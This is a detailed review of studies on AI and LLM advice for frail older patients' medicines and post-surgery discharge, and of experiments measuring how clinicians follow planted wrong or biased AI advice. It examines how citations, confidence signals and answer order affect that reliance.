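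The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients, and the system flagged all of them. It also correctly passed 59 of the 71 patients without one. Those are excellent results for a screening tool, but only 71 of the 206 patients (34%) had every problem named correctly and the right action proposed. Including the 59 it correctly passed, the system's output was fully correct for 47% of the sample.

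Normand and colleagues sorted the failures into 178 instances. Only 25 were factual, such as a wrong threshold or a wrong ingredient. The other 153 came from failing to fit the advice to the circumstances:

- In 51 the system was too sure of itself, usually acting where it should have gathered more information.
- In 49 it applied a guideline without adjusting for the patient.
- In 30 it misread how British care works, for instance treating two strengths of one tablet as a duplicate when the doctor had combined them to reach a dose.
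- In 23 it chose a sensible goal and an unsafe way of getting there.

The researchers told the model that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate and instructed it to consider whether a patient was receiving palliative care, but it still made mistakes on both points. Some of its overconfidence may have come from their instructions, which also required specific actions and ruled out vague advice.

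An experienced clinician judged that 92% of the failures would cause no harm or mild harm if someone followed the advice without review, and that 7.5% would cause moderate harm. One failure, an instruction to stop a heart-rate drug immediately, could have caused severe harm.

The Veterans Affairs hospital in Durham, North Carolina, and Duke University are running a test closer to geriatric practice. *Evaluating Generative AI for Deprescribing* (Pavon, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan to compare a chatbot's advice on 100 de-identified cases with that of pharmacists, geriatricians and nurses. The comparison covers the choice of medicine, tapering schedules and patient education. The paper is a conference abstract that gives the design but no results. The chatbot appears to use GPT-3.5, so even good results would apply to an obsolete model.

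All the language models in these tests now have successors, which probably make fewer mistakes. But even a better model can't use a blood result or a patient's wish that nobody has recorded.

### Where to go after surgery

The SURGE-Ahead team in Ulm has published results for its discharge model. The model builds on Leinert, Brefka and colleagues (2025), *Standard-of-care vs expert-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients*. Between February 2023 and March 2024, the team screened 1,291 patients and enrolled 178 who were 70 or older, were awaiting an operation and scored as at risk on a short questionnaire. The team excluded people with limited ability to communicate and those likely to die within three months. The 169 enrolled patients who reached discharge had an average age of 80; three-quarters were trauma patients, and 11% had a dementia diagnosis.

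A geriatrician visited each patient in the three days before discharge and recorded a recommendation for home, an acute geriatric ward, a rehabilitation facility or a nursing home. The geriatrician considered the assessment data and the patient's care needs and preferences. The surgical team did not see the recommendation. At the end of the study, two geriatricians reviewed every case with the full chart and three months of follow-up data, and settled on a final recommendation.

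The patient's actual destination differed from that recommendation in 45 of the 169 cases (27%). The geriatricians would have sent 79 patients home, 75 to an acute geriatric ward and 6 to a nursing home. In practice, 104 went home, 41 went to an acute geriatric ward and 17 went to a nursing home.

In *Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients*, Kocar, Rieger and colleagues (2026) trained the model on the geriatricians' recommendations, treating them as the right answers. The model consists of simple yes-or-no rules. One rule checks whether the patient scored 50 or less on the Barthel Index, a 100-point scale of independence in daily activities, three days after the operation. Training adds the rules one at a time, each chosen to correct mistakes left by the earlier ones. The team preferred this method to more opaque ones because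 a doctor can trace a suggestion back to thresholds such as the Barthel cutoff.

Because they had only 169 patients, the team also tried adding 82 records from a trauma registry to the training data. They split the 169 patients into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated the groups until they had a prediction for every patient.

The model's recommendations matched the geriatricians' in 138 of 169 cases (82%), compared with 73% for usual care. They matched for 72 of the 79 patients the geriatricians would have sent home, 62 of the 75 for an acute geriatric ward, and 4 of the 6 for a nursing home. The model never recommended rehabilitation, so it missed all 9 patients the geriatricians would have sent there. It recommended sending home 14 patients whom the geriatricians wanted to keep in some form of inpatient care.

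These figures probably overstate the model's performance somewhat, as Kocar and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the settings that did best on the same test groups and had no separate patients to test the model on afterwards.

The study also reports 85% agreement for a "human-in-the-loop" approach, although no human took part. It set aside the 15% of patients about whom the model was least certain, whom a geriatrician would review in practice, and measured agreement on the rest. This removed about 25 patients but left roughly 22 of the model's 31 errors among the confident suggestions, which would reach the surgeon without a geriatrician's review. Even if the geriatrician got all 25 uncertain cases right, overall agreement would rise only to about 87%, unless the surgeon caught some of the remaining errors.

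### Experts as the answer key

In the Ulm study, "correct" means that the model agreed with two geriatricians. Some evidence suggests that their opinion was worth following. Three months later, 49% of patients who had not gone where the geriatricians recommended had lost independence in daily activities, compared with 23% of those who had. The proportions who had returned to hospital were 24% and 10%, respectively. Both differences remained statistically significant after adjustment for frailty and other factors.

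But the geriatricians could see the three-month follow-up data when they settled their final recommendations. If a patient went home and was back in hospital within weeks, they might naturally conclude that home had been the wrong choice. Hindsight may therefore explain some of the link between a mismatch and a bad outcome. A cleaner analysis would use only the recommendation the geriatrician wrote down before discharge.

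The answers also depended on local circumstances. Of the nine patients recommended for rehabilitation, three got that recommendation only because a bed was available, and would otherwise probably have gone home to wait. No model could learn this from a patient's health data. The geriatricians also considered patients' preferences, which the model's inputs did not include. Kocar and colleagues offer a simplified version that can be scored by hand, in which four points or more indicates an acute geriatric ward. If Mrs Doyle still needs help with most things on the third day, she gets three points for that and one for her eleven medicines, which puts her at the threshold regardless of her wish to go home.

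The comparison with usual care is also a little unfair to the surgeons, because the model was trained on the geriatricians' answers, while the surgeons had never seen them and had to find each patient an available bed. The result does support the modest claim that the model can reproduce much of what these geriatricians would say when no geriatrician is available. The team is now running a trial to test whether patients do better with the model's advice.

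The medicine studies also have problems with their answer keys. In the British one, the clinician marked each case with the system's output on the screen. When the researchers reran the system on the same records, it left unflagged only 63% of the patients it had passed the first time. From such figures, Normand and colleagues calculate that the system should have agreed with a fixed standard in about 88% of cases on whether there was a problem, but it agreed with the clinician in 96%. They attribute the gap to anchoring, the tendency to judge in line with an answer one has already seen. If they are right, automation bias affected the answer key.

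At Yale, the emergency physicians ruled only on cases where GPT-4o and the students disagreed, so any mistake that both made counted as correct. The students were also an unreliable standard, since two of them who judged the same 75 medicines agreed only weakly on which to stop (kappa 0.33).

### Accuracy in the oldest and frailest

The worked example in the previous section was based on the assumption that a model would do worse on very frail patients. Most measurements by age are consistent with this, but they come from models that predict risk rather than give advice. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who goes on to have the event above one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

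In three studies, predictions were less accurate for older people. *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100* reports an AUC of 0.745 for predicting death within a year at ages 85 to 89, and 0.673 at ages 100 to 105. In *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, a model that predicts how well nursing-home residents will manage daily activities a year later scored 0.808 for people under 60 and 0.717 for those aged 80 and over. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* found a smaller drop, from 0.773 in people under 65 to 0.732 in those aged 80 and over, for a model that detects heart disease from electrocardiograms. The model's risk estimates also became less reliable. By contrast, *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* describes an intensive-care model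 that was slightly worse at detecting risk in patients under 50.

A lower AUC in very old patients means that an accuracy figure for all adults is likely to be too optimistic for Mrs Doyle. It doesn't prove that the software has lost its advantage over a clinician, because so many very old patients are ill that doctors might also find them harder to tell apart.

The best evidence on AI advice also comes from Britain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on fifteen or more. Scores also fell with age and the number of long-term conditions, but these three factors were so closely correlated that Normand and colleagues could not separate their effects. Together they explained only 10% of the variation in scores, so many patients with simpler cases also got bad advice.

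In Ulm, the patients on whom the model and the geriatricians disagreed took more medicines than the others (an average of 10.6, against 8.5). They were also slightly frailer, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The model matched the geriatricians for 15 of the 19 patients with dementia, about the same rate as for everyone else, but 19 patients are too few to show whether dementia affects agreement.

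### Which errors are hardest to notice

None of these studies measured how noticeable the errors were, so what follows is a judgement from the examples.

Factual errors are the easiest to catch. The system in the British study mistook Monomil XL, a brand of a common angina drug, for an anti-clotting drug in one case, a blood-pressure drug in another and an opioid in a third. A pharmacist would spot these errors at once, and anyone else could look the drug up. Automatic look-up in a drug database could stop many such mistakes from reaching a clinician.

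Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen to question. In 28 of the British patients, every problem the system named was real, but it missed others. A doctor who checked each item would have found them all correct and might reasonably have stopped there. The system often missed a high anticholinergic burden, which Mrs Doyle's bladder drug adds to. Good advice can also leave out something important. For a 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment, the system rightly recommended stopping amitriptyline, an anticholinergic antidepressant, but advised stopping it immediately when she needed a gradual reduction. The geriatricians who marked GPT-5's answers noticed what was missing because they knew what a full answer contains. An orthopaedic surgeon often wouldn't, so omissions are probably the hardest errors for him to catch.

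Clinicians who don't know a patient will find it very hard to notice when advice ignores that patient's goals. The British sample included a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure and kidney disease who had come off aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The system recommended restarting all four. The reviewing clinician thought this was inappropriate at her stage of life, but a doctor who had never met her and looked up each drug would probably have found a guideline supporting it.

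## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

To test directly whether clinicians notice wrong advice, researchers give them cases with known answers, make some of the AI's advice wrong, and measure how often the clinicians answer correctly. The main experiments concern breathlessness, general diagnosis, mammograms and children's ears. None was designed to test geriatricians or involved deciding whether to stop a medicine, so applying the results to Mrs Doyle is again an inference. One experiment did use a model with a crude bias about people of her age.

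### A model biased by age

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 American states. They worked through vignettes (short written cases) about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or clearing enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

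The first two vignettes had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. The next six included predictions, three from a standard AI model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap over the X-ray showing the areas that most influenced the prediction.

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, so it would have done the same for Mrs Doyle, at 84, whatever was wrong with her. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team trained the model to estimate age from the X-ray, then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

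Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians made three judgements per patient, so a loss of 11.3 points means about one extra mistake for every three patients. The standard predictions without heatmaps prevented about one mistake for every twelve patients. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity: clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. An 84-year-old with a false diagnosis of pneumonia might get antibiotics she doesn't need while her heart failure goes untreated.

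The 11.3-point figure pools all the biased predictions, only some of which came from the age model, so it can't show how far clinicians would follow a model that was wrong specifically about the very old.

The heatmaps were a test of a safeguard favoured by the US Food and Drug Administration, which had called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the faults in these heatmaps obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. But with biased predictions, the heatmaps improved accuracy by only 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. That range is compatible with no benefit, but also with recovering more than half of the lost accuracy, so the result does not show that explanations are useless. Clinicians who had the heatmaps still did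 clearly worse with the biased models than with no AI.

### Trained doctors and a language model

Perhaps those clinicians knew too little about AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

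Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, then scored the reasoning based on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

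The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with partly wrong advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

Those averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the second group would have scored about 62% on the three cases with flawed advice, and its first-choice diagnosis would also have been right about 62% of the time. The flawed advice would then have lowered performance on those cases by roughly twice the overall difference between the groups. Even so, the physicians would have diagnosed those cases correctly more often than not, either because they recognized that the advice was wrong or because they never looked at it.

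The trial compared wrong advice with good advice, not with no advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk on this research, mistakenly calls the comparison group "unassisted", which changes the meaning of the result. If a physician would have scored 62% alone on the flawed cases, seeing wrong advice didn't lower her score; she only missed the help that the other group got. Jabbour and colleagues also tested clinicians without predictions, so they could show that clinicians did worse with biased predictions than with none. This trial can't show whether wrong advice made physicians do worse than they would have alone or they only lacked the help of good advice.

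The trial does not prove that training is useless. Sánchez points out that it had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it. KAUST mentions another trial in which a course in AI literacy raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. Training may well help doctors make better use of good advice while leaving them vulnerable to bad advice. Qazi's group has since run a trial of a behavioural nudge aimed at reducing that vulnerability.

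### Experience in the task

Knowing the task might protect a clinician against wrong advice better than knowing about AI. Dratsch and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a newly developed AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the supposed system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

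Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, ran a similar test in Swedish primary care. The 259 participants were 33 general practitioners, 148 doctors training in general practice and 78 medical students. They looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and decided whether each showed a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities attributed to a fictitious AI. Its top suggestion was right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

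The table shows the effect of wrong advice at each level of experience. For mammograms, it compares wrong advice with correct advice. For eardrums, it compares participants' answers after wrong advice with their own unaided answers to the same three photographs.

| Group | Accuracy for comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
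| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Eardrums: medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Eardrums: up to 5 years' work | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Eardrums: 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| Eardrums: 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

When the advice was wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the best group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

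The most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 points, more than any other group's, although Hedman and colleagues write that wrong suggestions did not mislead them. The claim seems to rest on an index they call automation bias. Judging by the overall counts, this is the number of right answers that participants gave up after wrong advice, divided by the number they kept. Hedman and colleagues treat only values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, and the most experienced group had a value of 0.9. But 0.9 means that these doctors gave up nine right answers for every ten they kept, so they kept about 53% of their right answers after wrong advice. The students, with a value of 1.4, kept 42%.

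A second index in the paper measures uptake of correct advice in the same way. It was about 60% for the most experienced doctors and 48% for the students. Both rates were higher among the more experienced doctors, which suggests that they were better at telling good advice from bad. They lost more points partly because they had more right answers to begin with.

Across all participants, uptake was 51% (784 of 1,530 cases) and resistance was 46% (148 of 322). The uptake figure is questionable because its underlying counts imply an overall accuracy with AI of 70%, while the paper reports 75%. The resistance figure is consistent with the rest of the paper, but it may overstate how persuasive the AI was because the three photographs with wrong advice were hard. Unaided, participants got them right 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the other photographs, and people who are unsure of their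 answers change them easily.

Some participants also changed their answers for other reasons. In 44 of the 455 cases where the participant and the AI had both been wrong, the participant gave the right answer the second time. The study had no group that looked at the photographs twice without AI, so it is unclear how often participants would have changed their answers anyway.

Despite the three errors in the advice, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, according to the paper, because correct advice was six times as common as wrong advice. Participants' confidence also rose slightly, from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale. On the three photographs with wrong advice, their accuracy fell but their confidence stayed the same.

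### When the software flags nothing

All these experiments tested errors of commission. Sánchez describes one small study of errors of omission, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI.

The readers could find most of these cancers by themselves, but they missed more of them when the AI's prompts were missing. Eye tracking showed that the prompts changed where they looked only when the prompts were wrong. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors. Still, this result is the closest to what could happen when AI advice on a geriatric case leaves something out. The screening readers at least knew what a cancer looks like, whereas a surgeon may not know to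 look for a bladder drug like Mrs Doyle's.

### Is automation the cause?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If they are right, an experiment in which doctors do worse after errors are planted in an AI's output does not show that getting the errors from an AI made any difference. The same errors in a textbook or a colleague's note might have done as much damage.

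Earlier research on suggested diagnoses fits this view. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct suggestions than to reject incorrect ones. A related experiment varied whether physicians saw correct or incorrect suggestions first, and the order did not affect how they treated later ones. This casts a little doubt on the idea that the radiologists in the mammography study were so trusting because the first ten ratings were correct.

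Researchers could test whether wrong advice does more harm when participants believe it came from an AI. They would randomly assign participants to three groups. Two groups would get the same wrong advice in the same words, but one would be told that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a human expert. The third group would get no advice. Comparing the third group with the other two would measure the harm done by the wrong advice, and comparing the first two would measure how much of that harm comes from believing that an AI gave it.

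None of the four main experiments presented the same wrong advice as coming from two different sources. Jabbour and colleagues included a ninth vignette with a consultation from a hypothetical colleague, but this was a single opinion about an additional patient.

Sánchez describes an experiment that does compare the labels. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it impaired their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent. On this evidence the objection looks largely right. Much of what these experiments measure is how easily a plausible wrong answer sways a doctor who is unsure, so "automation bias" is a slightly misleading name for it.

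Labelling a piece of advice changes what people believe about its source, but a single session can't properly test the complacency that builds up over weeks of using automation.

Software also repeats its mistakes more widely than a colleague could. A consultant who suspected pneumonia in everyone over 80 would mislead her own team, and somebody would probably challenge her eventually. A model with the same fault would give the same wrong prediction on every ward that used it.

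A surgeon who accepts a bad discharge plan for Mrs Doyle harms her just as much whether he deferred to a machine or a colleague, so the dispute matters to a hospital mainly when it chooses a remedy. If doctors follow any confident source, warning them about AI in particular will do less good than making its advice easier to check.

### From planted errors to real patients

Half of the AI-assisted cases in the first experiment came with wrong or biased advice, as did half of the cases in the second for the group that received errors. The share was 30% in the mammography test and 14% in the eardrum test. Sánchez objects that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use produce. The high error rate undermines any estimate of how much accuracy a hospital would lose overall, but it is less of a problem for the finding that clinicians often follow an error when they meet one.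 Frequent errors might put clinicians on their guard, so that rarer errors on a ward would mislead them more easily.

The rates of wrong advice planted in these experiments are also more realistic for older patients' medicines than they look. In the test by Socrates and colleagues, more than half of GPT-4o's recommendations to stop a medicine were wrong, though GPT-4o is an older model.

In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, standard predictions without heatmaps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and biased ones lowered it by 11.3. With effects of that size, the AI would raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about one in five patients got a biased prediction. With heatmaps, the limit would be about one in three. Both limits are very approximate because the confidence intervals are wide.

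Vignettes distort measurements of clinicians' reliance on advice in both directions. They remove the independent evidence that a clinician could get from the patient. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that tests of how the eardrum moves would probably have improved accuracy, but their participants had only a photograph. On a ward, a doctor who doubts a prediction of pneumonia can listen to the patient's chest again. Clinicians are therefore likely to rely on advice more in a vignette than at the bedside. On the other hand, the physicians in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case, which is generous for a busy ward.

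*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on LLM support comes from static written cases like these. In that study, physicians heard AI suggestions during simulated consultations, while they were still gathering information. It also reports a sign of over-reliance, so the problem probably doesn't come only from the written format.

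The participants in these experiments also knew that their mistakes would not harm patients. People might take more care when the stakes are real, but there is some evidence that they still accept wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. Unnecessary anticoagulants can seriously harm older patients who fall.

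The same article cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors overall. This is the result closest to the case of Mrs Doyle's medicines. The alerts came from conventional decision support rather than an LLM, so the study is more relevant to the systems most hospitals use now.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports contrary evidence from a randomised trial in real care. The researchers checked whether physicians had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The paper describes this as compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content, and it is at least reassuring about wholesale copying. But physicians who ignored good advice would also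 have written unchanged notes, and the researchers did not plant any errors, so the result can't show what physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes an experiment at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan that used errors an AI had made itself. Twenty-two physicians read 16 vignettes based on real patients, and half of the physicians also saw the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. For eight of the vignettes, the list did not contain the correct diagnosis. The other physicians worked without the list, so the experiment had an unaided comparison group, which the trial in Pakistan lacked.

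An experiment on deprescribing could follow the same plan, using mistakes that AI systems have already made on real records. Two candidates from the British medicine reviews are advice to stop amitriptyline at once and advice to restart four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old. Surgeons, ward doctors, pharmacists and geriatricians would each decide alone, see the advice and decide again. Some of the advice would miss a problem instead of getting one wrong, and some participants would hear that a geriatrician had written the advice. The comparison between professions would matter most, because nobody yet knows how much worse surgeons are than geriatricians at catching the software's mistakes.

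## Experiments on how advice is shown

Because clinicians often follow wrong advice when it looks plausible, researchers have tested different ways of presenting it. They have added sources, confidence ratings and visible reasoning, varied whether the clinician or the AI answers first, and made people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A feature that only makes advice more persuasive will lead clinicians to follow both correct and wrong advice more often. A good feature would help them accept more correct advice or reject more wrong advice, without making them worse at the other.

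The main experiments used questions about skin disease, general diagnostic cases and examination questions. None took place in geriatric care, so applying their results to Mrs Doyle is an inference.

### Citations

A citation should make advice easier to check, because the clinician can read the source. Chanda and colleagues tested this with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, uses an LLM to answer from the results, and displays the passages used. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer with its passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

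With CORA, the 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, and only one physician did worse with CORA than without it. Overall uptake and resistance were both about 64%, but they depended heavily on what the physicians thought of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
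|---|---|---|
| Uptake of correct advice | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When a citation seemed supportive, physicians hardly distinguished good advice from bad. They switched to CORA's answer in 77% of the cases where doing so would correct a mistake, and gave up a right answer in 65% of the cases where CORA was wrong.

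Physicians had some reason to trust a supportive citation. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But 23 of the 48 wrong answers that physicians had a chance to resist also had apparent support from a citation.

The physicians may even have been too sceptical of answers without apparent support. In the 75 such cases where they and CORA disagreed and only one was right, CORA was right in 50. Always accepting its answer would have corrected 50 mistakes and replaced 25 right answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 25 right answers. The physicians corrected 17 mistakes and gave up 2 right answers, a net gain of 15. Their caution makes sense only if losing a right answer does more harm than correcting a mistake prevents, which is sometimes true in medicine.

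These results do not show that removing the citations would have restored resistance to 92%. Chanda and colleagues did not randomise how well the citations supported the answers. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the cited passage generously. The wrong answers with plausible citations may also have come from harder questions, on which physicians were less sure to begin with. The 34.8% figure is based on only 23 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 17% to 53%.

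The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so the rise in accuracy can't be attributed to the citations. Some of it might have come from looking at each question twice. The results do suggest that a physician's impression that a source backs the answer is a poor safeguard. A causal effect of the citations is also plausible, since Chanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which citations raised people's trust in an LLM's answers even when chosen at random. However, those participants were not experts and only reported their trust.

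Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn when the search found little, that show whether a source establishes the answer or only covers the same disease and drug, and that require a check before the clinician changes an answer. That check may need to be quite demanding, because these physicians already had to judge every citation before changing anything, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and they still abandoned 17 right answers after wrong advice.

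### Explanations in general

Other kinds of explanation have a mixed record. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

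The studies that looked separately at right and wrong advice also had conflicting results. In two, explanations made clinicians more willing to accept correct advice. In another two, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI. But in three, explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, because they helped persuade clinicians to follow it. The heatmaps that Jabbour and colleagues tested had no clear effect either way.

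A larger review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, seems more favourable. It covered 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of those, these features made the AI easier to interpret or improved diagnosis. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance. These groups add up to 60, so at least seven studies reported both kinds of result.

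The reviews differ partly because they count different things. By one standard, a heatmap is a success if doctors find it easy to interpret, even if it makes them no better at rejecting a false diagnosis. Jackson and colleagues' count is more relevant to a hospital worried about over-reliance, but its 13 studies differ so much in task and type of explanation that the count can't be read as odds of success. Only three of the 45 studies in their review concerned prescribing, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

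### Confidence signals

Software can show clinicians how much to trust a recommendation instead of explaining it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal on 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician received six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult or ignore. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six.

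One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light. The trial's registration, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, explains the calculation:

- Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each give a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the software averages the three.
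- If the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, the light is red.
- If it is above the benchmark but below 100%, the light is orange.
- The light is green only if all three ratings are 100%.

Averaging the models' ratings can hide a single low rating, which might be the right one. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 60% average about 82%, so the light is red. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 75% average about 92%, so it is orange. When two models give 100%, the light turns red only if the third gives less than 70%.

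Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the interval includes gains too small to matter much. The score also averages cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice, so it can't show whether physicians got better at following sound advice or at resisting flawed advice. More resistance seems the likelier explanation, because a red light is a direct warning. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points.

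The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Qazi and colleagues included the benchmark to remind physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes. But Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which showing clinicians an AI's performance figures increased their trust in it, so a figure of 95% might well reassure more people than it warns.

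A larger problem is that the three models that rate the advice can probably detect planted errors more easily than real ones. When researchers alter a sound answer, they may introduce a mistake that none of the models would have made. A real ChatGPT error comes from a weakness in ChatGPT, and GPT-5.1, one of the three models, may have the same weakness. The other two presumably learned from much of the same medical literature, so they could share it too.

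All three models will also share any error caused by a gap in the record. Mrs Doyle's earlier stroke appears only in the scanned letter, so all three could recommend stopping her anticoagulant, and their matching advice would reflect only the incomplete record they shared.

How much this matters depends on how often the models fail together. If each model misses one in five wrong recommendations, all three will miss the same one once in 125 if their failures are unrelated, but once in five if they always fail on the same cases. In that second case, the extra two models add nothing. The real rate is presumably somewhere in between, but a trial with planted errors can't measure it. Researchers would need to collect mistakes that ChatGPT has actually made and see what colour the light turns for each.

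A reassuring signal may itself cause harm. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI displayed high certainty. The Lahore team planned for this by keeping standard safety warnings on the screen even when the light is green, though clinicians may stop reading the warnings after a month of green lights.

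### Who answers first

Clinicians should be harder to mislead if they write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing the AI's advice before and after physicians gave their own answer, using a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. Seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to complete up to six vignettes.

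In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians answered using their usual resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise their answers. The AI also compared its opinion with the physician's, listing points of agreement and disagreement and briefly critiquing each diagnosis.

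| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician with usual resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median.) The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of clinician first to 7.6 in favour of AI first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The only study of order in Jackson and colleagues' review also favoured showing the AI's answer first.

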